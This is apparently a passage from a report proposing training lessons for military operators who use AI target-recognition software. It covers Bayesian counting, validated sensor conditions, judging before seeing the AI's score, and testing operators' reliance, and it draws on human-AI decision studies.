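In lesson 2, the answer "cannot tell from this" has to earn marks. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice suspended judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. In a further study of 831 people, higher stakes did not significantly change this effect. The form also needs a separate box for "cannot tell". Mandel notes that people often write 50% when they have no idea, and do this much less often if they can answer "don't know".

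Lesson 3 replaces the score with a measured figure, which users may otherwise never see. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend, a figure the software does not display. Officials might have overruled it more often if they had seen that figure, but nobody has tested this.

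### Counting out of 1,000

Lesson 4 has the best evidence. Steib, Büchter and colleagues, in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, tested 515 law and medical students. Four-fifths took one of four courses, each lasting about 32 minutes, and the rest took none. One test problem is similar to targeting. Face-recognition software at a football ground raises an alarm for 80% of banned fans and 1% of other people, and 0.5% of the crowd are banned. Out of 1,000 people, 5 are banned and 4 of them set off the alarm, as do about 10 of the other 995. So only about 4 alarms in 14, or 29%, are correct. A trainee could solve this problem first, then a similar one about vehicles on a mostly civilian road.

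The most successful course used a double tree. For vehicles, this would extend the kind of tree taught by Mandel by regrouping its counts into all flagged and all unflagged vehicles. The test problems gave only percentages, so students had to produce the counts themselves. The table shows the estimated share of problems solved by students with average school mathematics grades:

| Course | Before | Straight after | About 8 weeks later |
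|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

The double tree was also the only course that suited students equally well at every level of school mathematics, which matters for a unit whose operators have very different educations.

Most people remember counts better than a formula. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio found that 113 students did equally well at first whether they were taught with a formula, a table, a grid or a tree, but the formula group solved fewer problems than the others four weeks later. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* cites an experiment in which people taught with counts got about 90% right both immediately and five weeks later, while people taught the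 formula fell from about 65% to 20%.

Other results are less impressive. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews a study in which 47% of students taught with counts gave correct solutions two months later, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. A unit should therefore expect many operators to lose the skill within two months and schedule a refresher by then. The paper also describes South Korean medical students who already knew the formula and often did as well or better with it, so an operator with an engineering degree may not need to switch to counts.

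Developers could spare operators some of this work by having the software ask for the local share of military vehicles and draw the tree. According to *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, medical students given such trees answered faster and more accurately. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, an hour of training helped students solve problems stated in percentages, but they did no better than untrained students did when given the counts. The operator would still have to supply the local share, which is usually a rough estimate.

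### Conditions outside the tests

The exercise for lesson 5 uses a set of image records, each listing the sensor, viewing angle, weather and terrain. Trainees mark each record as inside or outside the validated conditions. A few records should match those conditions in everything except the traffic, which has become mostly civilian. For these, trainees should redo the count from lesson 4.

West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as tested "under these conditions", which suggests that people can use information about test conditions when someone gives it to them. There is no comparable evidence that operators notice a missing condition by themselves while watching several video feeds.

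### Judging before seeing the score

In Fogliato's study, eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own findings before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On findings where experts seldom disagree, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 91% and 90%, and judging first took no longer.

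The radiologists who judged first kept about 95% of the answers that the AI disagreed with. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion in such cases. A targeting unit that adopted this method would need a rule requiring a second look whenever the operator and the AI disagree.

Volunteers were much easier to sway. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. In one case, the AI's rating contradicted the statements. Of those who judged before seeing the rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the first group then saw the rating and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Of the 150 people, 67 settled on "medium", and few adopted the AI's wrong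 rating. In a second experiment with 260 people, the advantage of judging first also disappeared once people saw the wrong advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the images. After they answered, a robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those cases, their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Everyone answered before getting the robot's advice, so the study cannot show whether seeing the advice first would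 have been worse.

The radiologists worked in their own field and could look at the X-ray again. Holbrook's volunteers had only a memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds, and felt about 55% sure on average. Judging first therefore seems to protect people mainly when they have good grounds for their answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reviews earlier work and also finds the effect of the order unclear.

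Operators should record how sure they are as well as what they think. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence a person reported on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. With these records, a unit can check whether its operators' confident answers are right more often.

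Judging an object before seeing the system's label and score makes sense when the operator has time for a second look and can see enough to form a view. It is impractical for a soldier with three seconds to decide, and adds little when a person in the video is 12 pixels wide. If the system has found an object that nobody had noticed, the display could show the box around it but hide the label and score until the operator has made a judgment.

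### A 0.91 detection from an unvalidated angle

In this invented exercise, a drone's camera, pointed 70 degrees below the horizontal, shows a vehicle. The trainee first sees a box around the vehicle without a caption and writes "lorry-sized, canvas back, cannot tell whether military". The caption "military truck, 0.91" then appears. An infrared camera with its own classifier labels the same vehicle "civilian lorry".

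The trainee has the developer's test results for the label "military truck", which cover viewing angles of 20 to 45 degrees:

| Score | Test outputs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 150 | 93 | 62% |

The score of 0.91 falls in the middle row. Even in the tested conditions, detections in that row were right 78% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 83%. So the trainee can already reject reading the score as "91% likely to be a military truck".

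The angle is 25 degrees outside the tested range, so the 78% does not apply either. Other systems have usually become less accurate at new angles, so the trainee has reason to expect a lower figure, but can't use results from a different radar or camera to estimate how much lower.

The infrared result makes a military truck less likely if that classifier is any good. To see how much, suppose for a moment that the 78% did apply. Of 1,000 such detections, 780 would be military trucks and 220 civilian lorries. If the infrared classifier calls 10% of the military trucks and 80% of the civilian lorries "civilian", it will give that label to 78 and 176 of them. Only 78 of those 254 vehicles, or 31%, are military. Other assumptions give very different answers:

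| Chance of "military" before the infrared result | Military trucks the infrared calls "civilian" | Civilian lorries it calls "civilian" | Chance of "military" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10% | 80% | 31% |
| 78% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The trainee doesn't know which row is closest. All four rows also assume that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, which would be wrong if the steep angle causes errors in both. Every figure would be lower if the local share of military vehicles were lower than in the test.

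The trainee can conclude that there is probably a vehicle, that at least one classifier has mislabelled it, and that nobody has established what it is. The trainee has no basis for treating 91%, 78% or their average as the chance that a label is correct, or for assuming that the infrared camera is right. Neither label shows who is in the vehicle or whether an attack would be lawful, and the legal rules on doubt apply to anyone planning an attack.

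The quickest request is for another pass at an angle between 20 and 45 degrees. The trainee should also ask

- whether both sensors were looking at the same vehicle at the same moment;
- how accurate the infrared classifier is, and in what conditions;
- whether the developer has any test results near 70 degrees;
- what other intelligence exists about the vehicle and the road.

If none of this is available, the trainee reports "identification not established" and gives the commander both labels and the reason for the doubt. If the trainee reported only "military truck, 0.91", the commander would not know about the disagreement.

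Trainers also need cases where the angle is valid, the sensors agree and the label is right. Otherwise trainees can get full marks by answering "cannot tell" every time.

### Testing the operators

The trainer can sort the test images by score band and condition and plot one point for each group. The horizontal axis shows the share of the system's outputs that were correct, and the vertical axis shows the share the trainee accepted. The points should rise from left to right. A flat line means the trainee accepts outputs at the same rate regardless of how often the system is correct.

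Unlike a calibrated model's points, these need not lie on the diagonal. If 80% of a group's labels are right and the trainee has no other evidence, accepting all of them gives 80% correct decisions. Accepting a random 80% and rejecting the rest gives only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Where a wrong "military" label could lead to civilian deaths, the trainer may want trainees to accept far fewer labels than accuracy alone would justify.

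The plot cannot show whether a trainee accepted the right items within each group. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement with an AI is a poor measure for this reason, since someone who simply complies with an accurate system will score well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about car listings, counts four outcomes separately. Here they are for two invented trainees and 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct:

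| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 65 | 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 25 | 10 |

Trainees A and B each accepted 70 outputs, but A made 10 mistakes and B made 40. The trainer should count "military" and "civilian" labels separately, and record "cannot tell" as a fifth outcome.

The test should also record each trainee's answer before the score appears. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this lets researchers calculate the best result anyone could get by combining the person's judgements with the AI's. If that best result is poor and the trainee nearly reaches it, better images or a better classifier would help more than another lesson.

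Wrong outputs with high scores are the most important test items, and the test needs more than a few of them. A trainee who rejects all 10 such errors in a test could still accept up to 26% of such errors in general, at 95% confidence. If the test has 30 and the trainee rejects them all, the limit is about 10%. Trainers should tell trainees that these errors will be more common in the test than in the field. Otherwise, trainees may learn to distrust every high score.

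Trainees should also face similar images with and without time pressure, so that the trainer can compare wrong acceptances between the two conditions. The trainer could borrow the points and the second task from the virtual-reality experiment by Gardony and colleagues, who also deliberately put boxes around some civilians.

Steib's untrained students improved by about 11 percentage points just from taking a second test, so a trial of the lesson plan needs a randomly chosen comparison group that has not yet taken the course. Both this group and the trained operators should take a new test after about eight weeks. Whenever the developer updates the model, every operator should take another test with fresh images and the new accuracy table, because the correction they learned to apply to the old version's scores may be wrong for the new one.

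### What developers must supply

None of this is possible without information and software that only the developer, or an independent tester with access to the system, can provide:

- accuracy by score band for each label and condition, with the number of cases and the rule for what counted as correct;
- the share of real targets in the test, and how many targets and non-targets the system flagged, so that operators can redo the counts;
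- a list of validated conditions, and the sensor and viewing angle of every image;
- records of how often two sensors are wrong about the same object;
- practice images with known answers, including confident errors and missed objects;
- a display that can hide the label and score and log the operator's first answer;
- notice of every update, with new test results.

US policy already gives the armed services grounds to ask for much of this. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, quotes the Department of Defense's 2020 principles for AI, which call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and personnel with an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. Johnson also lists training as a procedural safeguard, a measure that supplements the system's design.

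If a developer cannot supply the accuracy table, trainers can still teach lessons 1 and 2, but operators will have no measured figure to use instead of the score. The unit would do better to hide the score in that case, because people tend to follow a displayed confidence whether or not anyone has checked it.
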